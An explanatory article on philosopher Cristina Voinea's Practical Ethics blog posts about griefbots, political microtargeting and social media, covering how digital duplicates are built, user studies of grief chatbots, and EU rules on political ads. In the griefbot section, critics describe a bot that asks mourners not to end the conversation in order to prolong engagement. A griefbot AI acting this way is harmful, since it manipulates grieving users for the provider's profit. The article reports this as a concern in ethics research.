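# Cristina Voinea's Practical Ethics blog posts on AI and digital duplicates

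## Which posts did Cristina Voinea write for the Practical Ethics blog?

Cristina Voinea is a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI and other digital technology. She is a Senior Research Fellow at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics at the University of Oxford. From 2023 to 2025 she held a Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowship (a European research grant) for a project on well-being and digital technology. According to an older biography from the institute, she received her doctorate from the University of Bucharest in 2019.

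The institute also runs the Practical Ethics blog. Its authors, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Practical Ethics Blog* page, are mostly researchers and staff from Oxford's philosophy faculty, who comment on current events for readers with or without a training in philosophy. Voinea's share of it is small. She wrote three posts, all in the first seven months of her fellowship:

- **13 November 2023.** In *On Grief and Griefbots* (2023), Voinea considers whether chatbots that imitate the dead help the bereaved or get in their way.
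- **26 January 2024.** In *Political Campaigning, Microtargeting, and the Right to Information*, she objects to political microtargeting, which means sending different political ads to different people on the basis of data about each of them.
- **March 2024.** Practical Ethics' *Social Media Platforms as Digital Slot Machines* is a short notice of a paper in which she and two colleagues compare social media platforms with slot machines, as devices for capturing attention at the user's expense.

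Only the griefbot post concerns AI copies of people. In the social media post, Voinea announces "a step back from AI".

Voinea's author archive on Practical Ethics still listed only these three posts in July 2026. The titles added to the blog between then and 8 September 2026 concern laziness, medical ethics and a lecture series. Other people wrote the blog's more recent posts on chatbots. Madeline Reinecke and three co-authors wrote about the UK's plan to ban romantic chatbots for under-18s, and Jeremy Gauntlett-Gilbert wrote about chatbots for mental health. No Practical Ethics byline between March 2025 and June 2026 includes Voinea, so she has no joint post under a colleague's name from that period, but she may have one from the preceding year. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Well-being in the Digital World* page, which lists the output of her fellowship, doesn't list one, but it also omits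 her March 2024 post, so that isn't much evidence.

### What became of the posts

The posts relate to Voinea's journal work in quite different ways. The griefbot post is the draft of an article and is labelled as one in a note at the top. The finished version, *On grief and griefbots* (Voinea, 2024), is a five-page peer-reviewed piece in *Think*, a journal that Cambridge University Press publishes for the Royal Institute of Philosophy. *Think* accepted it on 6 February 2024, twelve weeks after the post went up, and published it on 27 March.

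The social media post, by contrast, came after the paper it covers, and consists of a two-paragraph summary and a link. The paper, *Digital Slot Machines* (Voinea, Marin and Vica, 2024), takes up eleven pages in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. According to a published *Correction* (Voinea, Marin and Vică, 2024), Voinea wrote most of the first draft and Lavinia Marin wrote most of the second section. The post contains little beyond the paper's conclusions, so readers who want the argument will need the paper.

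The microtargeting post seems to have no journal version. Voinea doesn't cite any of her own papers in it or announce one, and none of the six publications on the Uehiro Oxford Institute project page deals with political advertising. The post makes a full argument, with endnotes, but there is no record of it being peer reviewed. Readers left nine comments, more than one of which drifted off topic.

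### How developers build a digital duplicate

A griefbot is one kind of digital duplicate, an AI system that imitates a particular real person, living or dead. The usual starting point is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on a great deal of text that produces text in reply to what it is given. At each step an LLM assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. In symbols, the model computes

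$$p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}),$$

where θ stands for the parameters, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. There are therefore two places to put a particular person: in the text so far, or in θ.

Suppose Marta, a retired bus driver, has died and left her daughter Ana 4,000 text messages. Marta disliked fuss and answered most bad news with "well, kettle on". Ana now types, "I didn't get the job."

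The easy method is to supply Marta's messages as context. The program places an instruction to answer as Marta, along with some or all of her messages, before Ana's line. "Kettle on" becomes a likely reply because the phrase appears in those messages after other pieces of bad news. The parameters don't change, so nothing of Marta remains if the messages are removed. With a bigger archive, such as thirty years of email, the program can first search for the passages relevant to Ana's message and supply only those, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

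Fine-tuning instead adjusts θ to fit Marta's messages. The developer turns the archive into training examples, each pairing something Ana wrote with Marta's reply, and trains the model further until it gives Marta's real replies a higher probability. The model can then produce "kettle on" without any of Marta's messages in its context. The two methods work well together. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) describe fine-tuning as a way to capture tone, style and preferences, and retrieval as a way to keep replies tied to the data available about the person.

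Neither method can supply facts that are missing from the archive. If Ana asks where her parents spent their honeymoon and no message mentions it, the system will either reply that it has no answer or generate a plausible one from its general training, such as a seaside town. Annoni and colleagues point out that even when the fact is in the archive, an LLM can still get it wrong while sounding confident.

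In the 2023 post, Voinea describes the process in one sentence, saying that a person's writings, photos, videos and so on go into an LLM "such as ChatGPT". This covers both methods without distinguishing between them. She also writes that griefbots "continuously learn and adapt". An LLM's parameters don't change while someone talks to it, but the service can store Ana's conversations and feed them back as context, so that next week's replies take account of this week's. The developer can also fine-tune the model again on the transcripts. All of this new material comes from Ana and the model, so Marta's share of the text shrinks as the conversations go on.

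The contents of the archive depend on the duplicate's purpose. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity*, one of the later journal papers, distinguishes task-specific copies from relational ones. To imitate a scholar's academic prose, a developer would fine-tune on the scholar's academic work and leave out messages to friends. A relational copy is meant to preserve the manner of a particular relationship, so it needs private material such as texts, letters, voice messages and journals. A griefbot is relational, so it requires the data people guard most closely, usually after the person can no longer object.

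The evidence on how well digital duplicates imitate people is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, a 2026 paper that Voinea co-wrote, cites work by Park and colleagues in which LLM simulations built from interview recordings reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Another team reached 80% using 60 pieces of conversational data. Annoni and colleagues cite an experiment with a model fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The experimenters asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, then had readers try to pick out Dennett's answer to each from among four unedited answers by the model. Experts on Dennett's work succeeded about 51% of the time and readers of a philosophy blog slightly less often, compared with the 20% expected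 from guessing. Annoni and colleagues count this as a failed Turing test. The readers did beat chance, but even the experts mistook a machine answer for Dennett's about half the time.

The Dennett study dates from 2024 or earlier, and current models are several generations newer, so its result probably understates what a developer could do today. The survey figures are only loosely relevant to griefbots, because predicting how Marta would answer a survey question about taxes is different from consoling her daughter in her voice. Ana, who knew Marta for decades, would also be harder to convince than any blog reader.

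### What is on sale

Voinea named three companies in 2023: HereAfter AI; You, Only Virtual; and Replika, which had already moved from griefbots to general AI companions. Annoni and colleagues still listed the first two among commercial services in January 2026, along with StoryFile, Eternos and Tavus. The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife* quotes a report in *Nature* of more than half a dozen ready-made platforms, whose developers claim millions of users. Most of the firms charge by subscription or by the minute.

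Some of these products play back recordings instead of generating new speech. According to *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*, a 2026 paper, HereAfter AI retrieves stories that the person recorded while alive, and StoryFile selects from answers filmed in advance. In the post, Voinea treats unpredictability as what makes griefbots distinctive. A service that only plays back recordings has very little of it, so one of her three examples, at least as it works now, is closer to a searchable album than to the kind of griefbot she is worried about.

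### Twin, doppelgänger, duplicate or SIM

In the 2023 post, Voinea writes of "griefbots" and "digital personas" but never uses the term "digital duplicate", which comes from later papers. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm used it in the title of a 2024 article. Voinea and her co-authors at first preferred "digital doppelgänger". *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* defines this as an AI program built to mimic, as closely as possible, a given individual's personality, style of speaking or writing, decisions, moral judgments, memory recall and other behaviour that language can encode. The definition is deliberately limited to language because convincing robot bodies were still at an early stage, while a chatbot was already possible.

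The most common name outside philosophy is probably "digital twin". *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses it for an LLM combined with rich data about one individual, as a stand-in for real people in surveys and market research. Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, use it for copies of both the living and the dead. Their example is LuFlot, a chatbot built on the works of the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The term comes from engineering, where it refers more strictly to a virtual model of a physical system, such as a turbine, that sensors keep up to date. Annoni and colleagues note that a car's dashboard display meets this definition, while a perfect but static 3D model of the car does not. A griefbot doesn't meet it either, because the person it imitates no longer supplies data.

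In a 2025 paper, "Digital Twins or AI SIMs?", Voinea, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Brian Earp objected to calling these systems "twins". They argued that the word doesn't convey the systems' distinctive feature, which is simulating aspects of a specific person's psychology. They also argued that a twin is a closely related but different individual, whereas the developer of such a system means to simulate that very person. They proposed "AI SIM" instead, short for AI Simulation of an Individual Mind.

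Annoni and colleagues also want to drop "twin", but for nearly the opposite reason. They think the word implies too much likeness. They argue that current systems fall short of even the least demanding reading of the metaphor, which requires only that the outputs resemble what the person would say, and fall much further short of readings that require a unified character or conscious experience. They suspect that "AI SIM" also overstates the likeness, and complain that Voinea and her co-authors don't specify which "aspects" of a psychology the system simulates. They suggest "role-playing system" or "linguistic pattern engine" as more modest terms, without committing to either.

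These two objections to "twin" are compatible, since one concerns whom the system imitates and the other how well it does so. "AI SIM" answers the first objection but does little to address the second, because a bereaved customer who hears of a simulated mind may well expect more than a customer who hears of a chatbot.

In a published reply, *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen (2026) accept that "AI SIM" describes what the systems are, but would rather place them on a spectrum that runs from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. Technical sophistication and ethical difficulty increase along the spectrum, so rules could tighten as a system moves up it, without anyone having to rename the system. But today's products would presumably cluster at the lower end, with none at replication, so people still need an ordinary word for what is on sale now.

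The people who disagree about the name have still written together. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, July 2026) treats "digital duplicates" and AI simulations of individual minds as two names for the same thing. Its co-authors include Porsdam Mann, Earp, Nyholm and Jurčys.

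## Do griefbots help people grieve or get in the way?

In *On Grief and Griefbots*, Voinea argues that griefbots could help people grieve or get in the way, depending on the mourner, how the mourner uses the griefbot and how the company designs it. She starts by asking what grief is for. Her worry about griefbots only makes sense if grief is useful as well as painful, because if it were only painful, a product that reduced it would be as welcome as a painkiller.

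### Grief as learning

Voinea starts with ancient philosophers, who mostly wanted people to grieve less. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates scolds his friends for weeping at his approaching death. The Stoic Epictetus advises people to remind themselves, when they kiss a wife or child, that they are kissing a mortal, so that the loss will hurt less. Seneca is gentler and allows tears but not wailing. Voinea concludes that "all schools of ancient philosophy" wanted to minimise or eliminate grief. Three examples, two of them Stoic, are weak support for such a broad claim, but she uses them mainly as a contrast.

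For the modern view she turns to Mary-Frances O'Connor, a clinical psychologist who studies grief and the brain. In O'Connor's account, a close bond teaches the brain to expect that the other person will always be around. After a death, semantic knowledge (general knowledge of how the world is) still includes the loved one, which conflicts with episodic memory (memory of particular events) of the bad news and the funeral. So Ana, the bereaved daughter in the earlier example, may reach for her phone to text her mother Marta a week after burying her. Grieving is the slow process of bringing the general expectation into line with the remembered death and replacing the habits that depended on the person being there.

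O'Connor has some data on how long this takes. Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025) describes a then-unpublished study in which she and her colleagues asked widows and widowers to track their daily ups and downs. At first, thoughts of the dead spouse brought more grief than people felt on other days. After two years, most reported less grief than average when they thought of their spouse.

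The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that people grieve for those who have become part of their practical identity, meaning the values, concerns and interests by which they understand who they are and decide what to do. A death therefore causes an identity crisis. The mourner asks what the relationship was, what she valued in it and how to live now. Her answers give her a kind of self-knowledge, which makes grief valuable even though it hurts. Drawing on Robert Nozick's *The Examined Life*, Voinea adds that a loving relationship contains a "me", a "you" and a "we", and that death leaves only a "me" that the other two used to define.

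Voinea says that Cholbi's account "mirrors" O'Connor's. The two are compatible, but they describe different kinds of learning. In O'Connor's account, Ana's brain has to learn that Marta won't answer, while in Cholbi's, Ana has to learn what Marta meant to her. A griefbot might slow down one kind of learning and help with the other. Voinea reaches roughly this conclusion, although she doesn't put it that way.

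### How a griefbot could get in the way

Voinea thinks griefbots are quite likely to disrupt grieving because, unlike photographs and letters, they reply, sometimes unpredictably. She worries about cognitive dissonance, though she doesn't expect many users to believe that the dead live on in a computer. Ana knows that Marta is dead, but while the replies are coming in she feels as if Marta were there. That could make the death harder to accept and stop Ana from learning to live a meaningful life without her mother.

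A simple learning rule helps to show what this argument assumes. (The rule is a textbook one, not O'Connor's, and the numbers are invented.) Let *V* be the strength of Ana's expectation that Marta will answer a message, from 0 to 1. After each message the expectation moves a little towards what happened:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}}),$$

where *r* is 1 for a reply and 0 for silence, and α sets the speed of learning. If *V* starts at 1 and α is 0.1, twenty unanswered messages bring it down to about 0.12. Now suppose a griefbot answers every other message. If Ana's brain counts those answers as coming from Marta, *V* ends up hovering around 0.5, however many messages she sends. If it counts them as coming from something else, they don't affect *V* at all, and the ten silences bring it down to 0.35 and falling.

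So the argument depends on whether the part of the mind that does this learning treats a griefbot's replies as replies from the dead person. Ana's sincere statement that "it's only a bot" doesn't settle this, because on O'Connor's account people can know that someone is dead and still expect them to call. O'Connor's theory doesn't settle it either. Voinea infers the harm from a theory of grief and offers no data on people who have used griefbots.

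Arriagada Bruneau and Araya (2025), in *A pessimistic approach to griefbots*, make a stronger version of the argument. They start from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and revises its model of the world when the predictions fail. After a death, the old model predicts poorly and has to change. They argue that griefbots obstruct and prolong this updating and leave the mourner with a more rigid model. They conclude that there is something inherently wrong with the idea of a griefbot, whereas Voinea thinks that good design could make one acceptable. Their conclusion relies on what they call the "Freudian view" of successful grief, which many grief researchers reject.

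O'Connor herself is closer to Voinea than to the pessimists. In the University of Arizona's *Benefits and Hindrances of AI When Grieving* (2024), she says the technology could interfere while the brain is relearning, but an avatar could help mourners heal if they remain aware that the person belongs to the past. She told Scientific American that people in the first shock of loss are especially vulnerable because many already feel the dead person is still present. In one study of people at this stage, about a third felt that the dead had contacted them.

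Voinea also worries that companies might use griefbots for advertising or manipulation, but she doesn't go into how. The philosophers Krueger and Osler argue more specifically in *Communing with the dead online* that if a company earns more the longer people talk to the bot, it has an incentive to sustain their grief. O'Connor gives the example of a griefbot that asks the user not to end the conversation. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of how the brain learns, and it is probably the strongest reason to worry about the products on sale.

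### The father's voice

The case for griefbots starts from the same feature. Voinea offers a kinder reading of Epictetus and Seneca, in which people may love others deeply as long as they remember that those others will die. Mourners can then keep alive the qualities they valued in the dead, and also who they themselves were in relation to them. But memory fades, and although a photograph or a voice message preserves an image of the person, it can't recreate Nozick's "we". Voinea thinks a griefbot can, because it replies.

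Voinea gives the example of a griefbot that reproduces her father's voice. Talking with it could bring back the feeling of being cared for by him and the reassurance of his calm. She might then realize that she loves and misses these things, and that perhaps she should build them into her relationships with other people. This would benefit the living morally as well as emotionally. She recommends chatting with the griefbot briefly and occasionally, with a sense of separation, rather than trying to get her father back.

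This example may not need a griefbot, since an old voicemail also has the father's voice and could well prompt the same thoughts. Ana's case is a better example. When she types that she didn't get the job, the griefbot replies "well, kettle on", and for a moment she is again the daughter whose mother won't let her make a fuss. A recording couldn't do that because it can't respond to that day's bad news.

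Voinea imagines a griefbot that "flawlessly emulates" a parent, but part of the benefit doesn't depend on accuracy. If a daughter realizes that she values calm by talking to a too-calm imitation of her anxious father, she has learned something true about herself. She has also learned something false about him, though, and about what the two of them were like together. Voinea presents the griefbot as a protection against forgetting how the dead "actually were", and accuracy matters a great deal for that.

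### Do the bereaved have to let go?

Many people who study bereavement would object to Voinea's summary of grief as "learning to let go". In Krueger and Osler's account, the older view, often attributed to Freud, was that mourners should detach themselves from the dead so they could form new attachments. Since the 1990s, the "continuing bonds" school has argued that healthy mourners often keep a relationship with the dead and change it over time. On this view, Ana's wish to keep talking to Marta isn't in itself a sign that her grief has gone wrong.

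Krueger and Osler think that chatbots can support such a bond by restoring what they call habits of intimacy, such as talking over the day, relying on someone to steady one's emotions, and sharing time. Much of their evidence comes from a bot that Eugenia Kuyda built after her friend Roman Mazurenko died in 2015. One friend used its "advice" option and felt he was getting to know Mazurenko better than before. Mazurenko's mother was grateful for the bot and said it gave her "the illusion that he's here now", which is close to what Voinea fears.

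They also answer the worry that people will use chatbots to replace the dead. First, they argue that a chatbot offers only "thin reciprocity". Ana can tell it about her day, but she notices that it has no day of its own to describe. Second, they argue that users treat the exchange as a kind of make-believe, much as people have always held imaginary conversations with the dead.

Voinea could accept most of this. She already grants that users know the person is dead, and she wants them to preserve the part of themselves that the relationship formed, which amounts to a continuing bond. "Letting go" could just mean giving up the expectation of an answer, and the continuing-bonds school doesn't deny that this has to happen. Undark's *Do 'Griefbots' Help Mourners Deal With Loss?* makes the related point that a strong continuing bond helps only when mourners can make sense of the loss.

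Voinea could also question the idea of thin reciprocity. Krueger and Osler say that chatbots help people adjust because they are imperfect copies, whose gaps push the user to change the relationship. The benefit Voinea hopes for comes from a flawless copy. If both are right, then as developers improve the imitation, griefbots will become better at reviving the "we" and worse at reminding mourners that it has gone.

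In *The Affective Scaffolding of Grief in the Digital Age* (2024), Fabry and Alfano describe griefbots more neutrally as affective scaffolds, things outside a person that shape the person's emotions. They compare griefbots with earlier technologies that mourners have used. This description fits Voinea's view that the effect depends on design, but we can't use it to determine whether a given griefbot does good or harm. Arriagada Bruneau and Araya also accept the description but still reach their pessimistic conclusion.

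Voinea doesn't take up any of these views in the peer-reviewed version of the post, published in *Think*. That version adds an abstract and changes some spelling and phrasing, but otherwise makes the same argument. It doesn't mention continuing bonds or any research on users.

### What researchers have learned from users

There was a little such research by then. *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, April 2023) reported interviews with ten mourners who had used chatbots, nine men and one woman, recruited through social media and forums. The participants were largely positive, and said that the bots never grew impatient with their grief. The researchers had thought that users might withdraw from other people, but the participants seemed more able to socialise. Most used the bots for less than a year, to get through the worst of their grief. But only five of the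 ten had talked to a simulation of the person they had lost, according to Undark. The others used chatbots in other roles, such as a friend. Scientific American describes all ten as users of "digital ghosts", which makes the study sound like better evidence about griefbots than it is.

For a larger study, *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for between one month and two years. Most had made their own with Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. The majority reported emotional relief, and one called the bot a crutch that could support her for a moment. Another felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said that talking to the imitation felt like being forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real.

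The findings on memory are less encouraging. Users chose what to tell the bot, corrected it when it sounded wrong, and tended to drop the dead person's faults. One woman said she would gradually forget her father's stern, stubborn side because she didn't want him to "become like that". Another showed her AI grandmother an old photograph and got a detailed story about a scarf on a windy day. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the event or the bot had made it up. Voinea recommends griefbots partly because memory is fickle, but in these cases they seem to have made it less reliable. Interviews can't show, however, how much the users would have idealised their relatives anyway.

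*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an experiment. Sixteen bereaved people each chatted with two bots, in random order, for about twenty minutes per bot. One bot spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips") and the other spoke about the person ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). A researcher passed messages to and from GPT-4, now an old model, and checked its replies, so each answer took 60 to 90 seconds. The model worked from the participant's description of the dead person, without an archive of messages.

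Participants found the first-person bot more immediate and worried more about coming to rely on it. The third-person bot encouraged reflection, but many ignored the framing and talked to it as if it were the dead person. With both versions, participants cared more about tone than facts. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. 'Ghost' of a Deceased Loved One?* (2026) reports that they minded invented facts less than a pet name, such as "champ" or "sweetie", that the dead person would never have used. One woman who had lost her mother said she got the closure she needed. Another participant wondered what sort of person someone would become after months of use.

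Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, interviewed 25 people in Guangdong, China, about the idea of griefbots. They didn't select people who had used one, so the interviews provide little evidence of griefbots' effects. Like Voinea, the participants traced both the comfort and the danger to the bot's ability to simulate the dead person's continued presence.

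These studies make it fairly plausible that a griefbot can comfort people in the short term, and that many users are well aware they are talking to a chatbot. They don't test whether griefbots slow down the learning that O'Connor describes. None of the researchers compared users with similar mourners who didn't use one. Most participants had volunteered or already chosen to use a chatbot, and people who tried a griefbot once and hated it are unlikely to be in a study that requires a month of use.

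The losses in these studies also tend to be poorly suited to answering the question. Ten of the 16 people in the study by Manning and colleagues had lost a grandparent, and half of Li and Lan's participants chose a grandparent too. Neither study included anyone who had lost a husband, a wife or a child, the deaths after which the brain has the most daily habits to relearn. Only two people in the Manning study had lost anyone within the past year, and O'Connor thinks a griefbot is riskiest in the first months.

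A proper test would randomly assign recently bereaved people to use a griefbot or not, and follow them for about a year. One outcome to measure is prolonged grief disorder, in which intense and disabling grief continues beyond six or twelve months. Xygkou and colleagues say it affects roughly 10% of bereaved people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group. The three studies of people who talked to chatbots had 52 participants in total.

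The average result of such a trial might also hide important differences between users. Robert Neimeyer, a grief therapist and one of Xygkou's co-authors, told Scientific American that 7 to 10% of bereaved people are persistently fearful and insecure in their relationships, and that they are the most likely to become addicted to a griefbot. A product could comfort most of its users and still seriously harm this group.

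### What Voinea asks of designers

Voinea ends with three demands. Companies should be open about how griefbots work and what they do with people's data. The bots should constantly remind users that they have no intentions or consciousness. And developers should anticipate harms and reduce them before release, instead of following what she calls the technology industry's "solve as we go" approach.

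Openness about data would help with the commercial worry, since it is harder to manipulate people who can see what a company does with their conversations. The reminders are more doubtful, because they correct a false belief, and Voinea has already said that false belief isn't the main problem. Ana can read "I am not conscious" every five minutes and still feel that Marta is there. The user studies also give some reason to think that reminders are weak. A bot that speaks in the third person gives a reminder in every sentence, yet many of the participants in the study by Manning and colleagues ignored it. One of Li and Lan's interviewees had an AI grandmother that said it wished to hug her, then apologised that it could only hug her "in emptiness". This reminder of sorts moved her so much that she apologised back. Users did lose the illusion when the bot got a memory wrong, but it would make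 little sense to design bots to make such mistakes.

Voinea's list also leaves out the conditions her own example depends on. The chats with the imitation father are occasional and brief, and none of the three demands would keep them that way. Limiting session length would, as would banning messages that urge the user to stay or preventing the bot from starting conversations. These measures affect how people use the griefbot, which matters more to her argument than what they believe about it.

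Voinea also doesn't say who should check for harms before release. Undark reported in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require apps to prove they do more good than harm as long as companies market them as wellness products and not therapy. Some academics have proposed treating griefbots as medical devices for use only under professional supervision. That would force companies to produce evidence before selling them, but it would also keep griefbots from people like most of those interviewed in 2023, who wanted something to talk to for a few months and then stopped using it.

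## Why does Voinea object to targeted political ads and to the design of social media feeds?

Voinea objects to targeted political ads because they hide part of a campaign from everyone outside the target group. She objects to social media feeds because they hold people's attention in ways that profit the platform and hurt many of its users. The two practices support each other, because the longer people scroll, the more a platform learns about them and the more precisely advertisers can target them.

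### How campaigns target voters

Voinea divides microtargeting into three steps. First, the campaign collects data. Parties once relied on public records and canvassing, but they now also buy data on people's income, purchases and browsing from marketing companies such as Acxiom and Experian, and combine it with data held by Google and Facebook. Second, the campaign profiles people, using statistics to predict how each person will behave. Some profiles cover only demographics, while others include values, prejudices and emotional triggers. Finally, the campaign makes ads and tests them, typically by showing different versions to the same kind of audience and keeping whichever gets the better response.

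Citing Martin Moore's book *Democracy Hacked*, Voinea says that Trump's 2016 campaign ran fifty thousand versions of its main ads. But she adds that the versions often differed only in details such as background colour or font size. Those details don't affect what a voter learns about Trump's policies, and her argument only concerns ads that tell people different things. An LLM can now write thousands of those cheaply, so the figure may be a better guide to future campaigns than to the one in 2016.

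In *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe*, Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) give a similar three-step account and distinguish microtargeting from ordinary targeting. A green party uses ordinary targeting if it sends one message to a whole neighbourhood in Amsterdam. It uses microtargeting if it divides the neighbourhood by what people care about, promises solar panels to some and fewer cars to others, and skips those who would never vote for it.

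### The argument from the right to information

Voinea's argument against unregulated microtargeting has roughly this form:

1. Citizens have a right to information that bears on their fundamental interests.
2. Voting is one of those interests, and people can't choose between candidates without knowing what they stand for.
3. Candidates now make much of their case in online ads.
4. A microtargeted ad reaches only the people the campaign selects.
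5. So microtargeting restricts everyone else's right to information.

She supports the first premise with the example of a government that hides that the tap water is contaminated. People need that information to stay safe, so they have a right to it. Likewise, she says, voting without information about the candidates would be a gamble.

Suppose a candidate for mayor uses targeted ads to promise homeowners that she will block a housing estate next to them, and to promise renters across town that she will build it. A shopkeeper who belongs to neither group hears nothing about the estate, and no reporter or rival can expose the contradiction without seeing both ads. Voinea mentions contradictory promises as a separate concern, but the example also supports her main argument, because it shows that the people who miss out aren't a fixed minority. Each group misses the other's ad, so in a campaign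 with many such ads, nearly everyone misses most of them.

Dobber and colleagues describe a real case that comes close to this. The Dutch party DENK, which appeals to immigrants, targeted people who used a SIM card designed for cheap calls outside the EU. It also experimented with a fake ad that appeared to come from Geert Wilders' Freedom Party and promised to "cleanse the Netherlands" after the election. Dobber and colleagues note that a party could easily send such an ad only to those SIM card users. Wilders' party might then never find out about the ad, and so never deny making it.

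The argument is about access to information, so it doesn't depend on whether the ads persuade anyone. Even if the ads change no votes, the shopkeeper still doesn't know what the candidate promised. A highly manipulative billboard in the town square may do other harm, but it doesn't violate the right to information.

This protects Voinea's main argument from one common objection. According to *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion* (2017), much of the concern about targeted ads is a "third-person effect", in which scholars and journalists assume that the public is more influenced by ads than they are. That is still a problem for her side remark that campaigns exploit people's biases.

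Research on people who see the ads is also less relevant than it looks. *From informed to overwhelmed* (2026), a study that surveyed people three times during an election campaign, found that those who saw more microtargeted ads also reported more interest in politics. The ads may have made them more interested, or campaigns may have targeted people who were already interested. If the second explanation is right, the least engaged voters also get the least information, which would strengthen Voinea's case.

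### Where the argument is weak

The third premise is the weakest. Voinea says that candidates' positions are "now mostly expressed in online political ads", but she offers no evidence for this, and near the end of the post she grants that voters also have television, newspapers, radio and conversation. A voter who misses an ad can usually learn a candidate's position elsewhere. This doesn't defeat her argument, though, because microtargeting mostly hides the differences between what a candidate tells different people. The shopkeeper can read the candidate's official housing policy in the local paper, but he won't learn there what she promised the renters unless a reporter happens to see the ad.

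But campaigners have always told different people different things. When a canvasser talks to a homeowner, the renters across town don't hear it, and hardly anyone thinks this violates their rights. Voinea acknowledges that microtargeting is older than social media and says that computers have made it cheap to do on a large scale. Scale could well matter, because a candidate making contradictory promises on ten thousand doorsteps would need many volunteers, and one of them would probably reveal the contradictions. On this reading, the objection is to campaigning that is both large-scale and secret, not to every ad that someone doesn't receive.

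By Voinea's own reasoning, a public archive of ads would mostly satisfy the right. She says that people who avoid media they disagree with, unlike those whom a campaign leaves out, know the information exists and can look it up later. An archive would let the shopkeeper do the same. He probably wouldn't read it himself, since fifty thousand ads at ten seconds each would take about 139 hours, but journalists and rival campaigns could search it for him. The bigger problem is that an archive would miss ads that nobody declares. Voinea points out that Joe Biden and Donald Trump both enlisted Instagram influencers without marking the posts as political ads.

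One reader commented that the post "fudges" the difference between obligations to disclose and openly publishing. The complaint is fair, because Voinea's examples involve different duties. A government should tell everyone about poisoned water, an employer has to tell its workers about toxic materials, and a psychologist may have to warn the authorities, but not the general public, about a dangerous patient. If a candidate's duty were like the psychologist's, she could meet it by filing her ads with a regulator. Voting seems to require more, because every voter has to make the choice. Publishing the ads where anyone can find them would be enough, without showing every ad to everyone.

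Judit Bayer, who works on media law, made nearly the same argument four years before Voinea, in *Double harm to voters* (2020). A short conference version, *The Double Harm Caused by Political Micro-Targeting* (2021), says microtargeting "robs non-targeted voters" of what the targeted ones are told. Voinea's endnotes don't mention Bayer. The main difference is that Bayer relies on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects both the freedom to speak and the freedom to receive information. A court would therefore have to balance two freedoms protected by the same right.

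Voinea's version doesn't depend on European law, so it applies equally to American elections. But Bayer deals more directly with the downsides of restricting political speech. Dobber and colleagues reported in 2019 that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet considered a microtargeting case, but had given paid political ads on television the highest level of protection. That protection isn't absolute, and many European democracies have banned such ads during elections for decades.

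### What happened when Europe regulated the ads

The European Union has since passed a law, Regulation 2024/900, that does much of what Voinea's argument seems to require. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Every political ad must carry a label showing who sponsored it and whether the advertiser used targeting. Advertisers can use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected it from the people concerned and got their explicit consent. They can't build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions. The Commission must set up a public archive that keeps online political ads for seven years after they last appear.

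The consent rules protect privacy, which Voinea sets aside in her post. The shopkeeper still can't see an ad that goes to a consenting renter. The labels don't help either, since only people who see an ad can read its label. The archive does answer her argument, but not completely. Very large platforms must make ads available there from the moment of publication, but smaller publishers get 72 hours, so an ad they first run two days before a vote could legally reach the archive after the polls close.

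Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU. Google's Kroeber-Riel (2024), in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, complained that the law defined political advertising too broadly and that there was no reliable data on local elections across 27 countries. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta objected mainly to the limits on targeting, which it expected to make ads less relevant. Meta stopped running the ads on 6 October 2025.

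Taken strictly, Voinea's argument gives no reason to object to this outcome, because if nobody receives an ad, nobody is left out. But the shopkeeper knows no more than before, and the homeowners and renters know less. In a joint statement, *Google's Political Advertising Ban in Europe Will Restrict Political Discourse Online*, a group of civil society organisations argued that the withdrawal restricts voters' access to political information and favours established parties. They also noted that Google would still have to identify political ads in order to remove them. If people have a right to information, the amount of information available probably matters, as well as how evenly campaigns share it.

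The German state elections of September 2026 gave an early indication of what replaces the ads. Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, found that campaigns had moved money into events, regional newspapers and posters. Martin Fuchs, a political communication analyst, told Dachwitz that Saxony-Anhalt had 40,000 more posters than at the previous election, and that posters are the only way to give all voters a common base of information. A Green campaigner added that people on the right have to see the left's posters, and vice versa. Posters can't select individual viewers as microtargeted ads do, so on this point Voinea should welcome the change.

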